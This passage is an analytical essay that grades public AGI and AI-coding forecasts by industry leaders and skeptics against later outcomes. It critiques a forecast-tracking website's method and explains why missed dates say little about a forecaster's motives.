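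Whether Amodei's claim came true depends on whose code he meant. In March 2025 he said "we'll be there in three to six months", quoted in Michigan Public's *Tech CEOs say the era of 'code by AI' is here* (2025). The Information took him to mean all code and noted that the deadline had passed. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* concludes that the forecast was probably false in a straightforward sense even at his own company, though he had called it "absolutely true". Fortune (2026) reports that by January 2026, staff at Anthropic and OpenAI were saying that AI wrote all of their code. That was ten months after the forecast, within Todd's range of six to 18 months.

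The January figures come from people such as Boris Cherny, who runs Anthropic's coding product and benefits if others believe the figures. He did not think most of the industry had reached similar levels yet, but he expected it to within months.

Intelligibberish's *AI Prediction Scorecard* (2026) quotes Altman as writing that in 2025 "we may see the first AI agents join the workforce" and materially change what companies produce. Because he wrote "may", the prediction could never be false, and he set no threshold for a material change. Coding agents were already doing paid work in 2025, so a generous reader could call the claim right, but a reader who expected agents to raise the output of ordinary companies would call it late or wrong.

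His June 2025 forecast about novel insights did better. Todd notes that by October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of open problems in mathematics, which few people had predicted. Mark Zuckerberg hedged his forecast with "probably" and "maybe", and didn't name the project. Tang Jie predicted that a new paradigm would "definitely" emerge in 2026, but in July he wrote that existing methods were gradually solving problems that people had thought needed one.

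A commenter on *The case for AGI by 2030* says Amodei missed an earlier forecast. In 2023 Amodei told Patel that something much like AGI could be two to three years away, and in early 2025 he again said two to three years. If both forecasts were for the same thing, his date slipped by one year for every year that passed, as Musk's did. But in 2023 he was describing a model that would seem like a well-educated person in about an hour's conversation, which is much easier to achieve than powerful AI and which current chatbots arguably manage.

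### Checking the AI Forecast Ledger

AI Forecast Ledger, a website that grades public predictions, comes to a harsher conclusion. In September 2026, its *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) listed 11 forecasts. Five had been settled, and only one of those had come true. The four misses included the claims by Musk, Amodei and Altman about 2025.

The site uses "missed" both for a forecast that came true four months late and for one that may never come true. Of those three misses, only Musk's is fairly clear. The fourth is Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 claim, made while he worked part-time at Google, that deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years. The site grades it by the number of radiologists, which rose 17.3% between 2014 and 2023. The increase refutes his advice to stop training radiologists, but it doesn't show whether software reads scans better than they do.

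The site's choice of forecasts matters more than its grading. It logs "the loudest public predictions", which are likely to be bolder than most, so its success rate of one in five is weak evidence about company leaders in general. The only success was Eliezer Yudkowsky's bet that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and he doesn't run an AI company. The site leaves out OpenAI's research goal and Altman's forecast about novel insights, as well as Microsoft and Amazon. The August issue of the AI Forecast Ledger had 12 forecasts, but one of them, about agents earning revenue, was gone by September. The site also uses two AI models to check verdicts, one of which is Musk's Grok.

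### Cautious claims under the same rule

Satya Nadella and Andy Jassy have missed no AGI dates because they never gave any. Nadella proposed 10% world growth as the real test of AGI but didn't say when he expected it, so there is no date to check. If he meant that economic change would lag behind laboratories' announcements, the lack of a visible effect on GDP supports him. His dismissal of milestones as "benchmark hacking" now looks weaker, since a company can't prepare for problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades the way it can for a benchmark.

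Jassy wrote in April 2025 that AI would "increasingly" change coding, search and shopping. He was right about coding, but any increase would have made him right. Giving him the same credit as someone who named a month and a percentage would reward vagueness.

Hassabis's January 2026 range doesn't begin until 2031, so nobody can call it wrong yet, and the AI Forecast Ledger lists a similar forecast of his as pending. But he replaced the range within months because progress had surprised him. If his October forecast is right, even the start of the January range was at least a year too late. An accuracy score that counts only missed deadlines would not record this error, because the event would have happened before the forecast date.

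Cautious forecasts by skeptics outside the companies can be scored when they are specific. Gary Marcus predicted that no single system would complete more than four of a set of difficult tasks by the end of 2025, and *2025 in AI predictions* marks him correct. But he was wrong when he called former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt's July 2025 forecast of rapid progress in mathematics "pure fantasy", as Todd recounts.

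### Why accuracy doesn't reveal motive

A date announced out of self-interest can still turn out to be right. If a founder privately expects AGI in five years but announces three to please investors, and progress then speeds up so that it arrives in three, the announcement will have been accurate and the founder's honest estimate two years too late. The 2054 forecast for a major mathematical problem came from researchers who had little reason to mislead anyone, yet it appears to have been about 28 years too late. One forecast in *2025 in AI predictions* gave a 60% chance that an OpenAI reasoning model would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. That didn't happen, but even when a forecaster is sincere and perfectly calibrated, events given a 60% chance fail to happen 40% of the time.

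One missed date only slightly raises the odds that a leader is shading his forecasts. Suppose sincere leaders miss half of their dates, leaders who shade miss 70%, and a listener initially considers the two types equally likely. After one miss, the chance that the leader is shading rises from 50% to 58%. After three independent misses, it is 73%. No leader here has enough clearly scored forecasts to support a much stronger conclusion, and a sincere optimist could also miss 70% of his dates.

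How a speaker responds to a missed date is more informative than the miss itself. Lifland and Kokotajlo published a calculation showing that their scenario had predicted faster progress than actually occurred, and Hassabis explained why he moved his date. Musk gave no such explanation. Redwood Research's main complaint about Amodei is that he neither clearly retracted his forecast about code nor supported it with precise figures, when he had an incentive to say it had come true.
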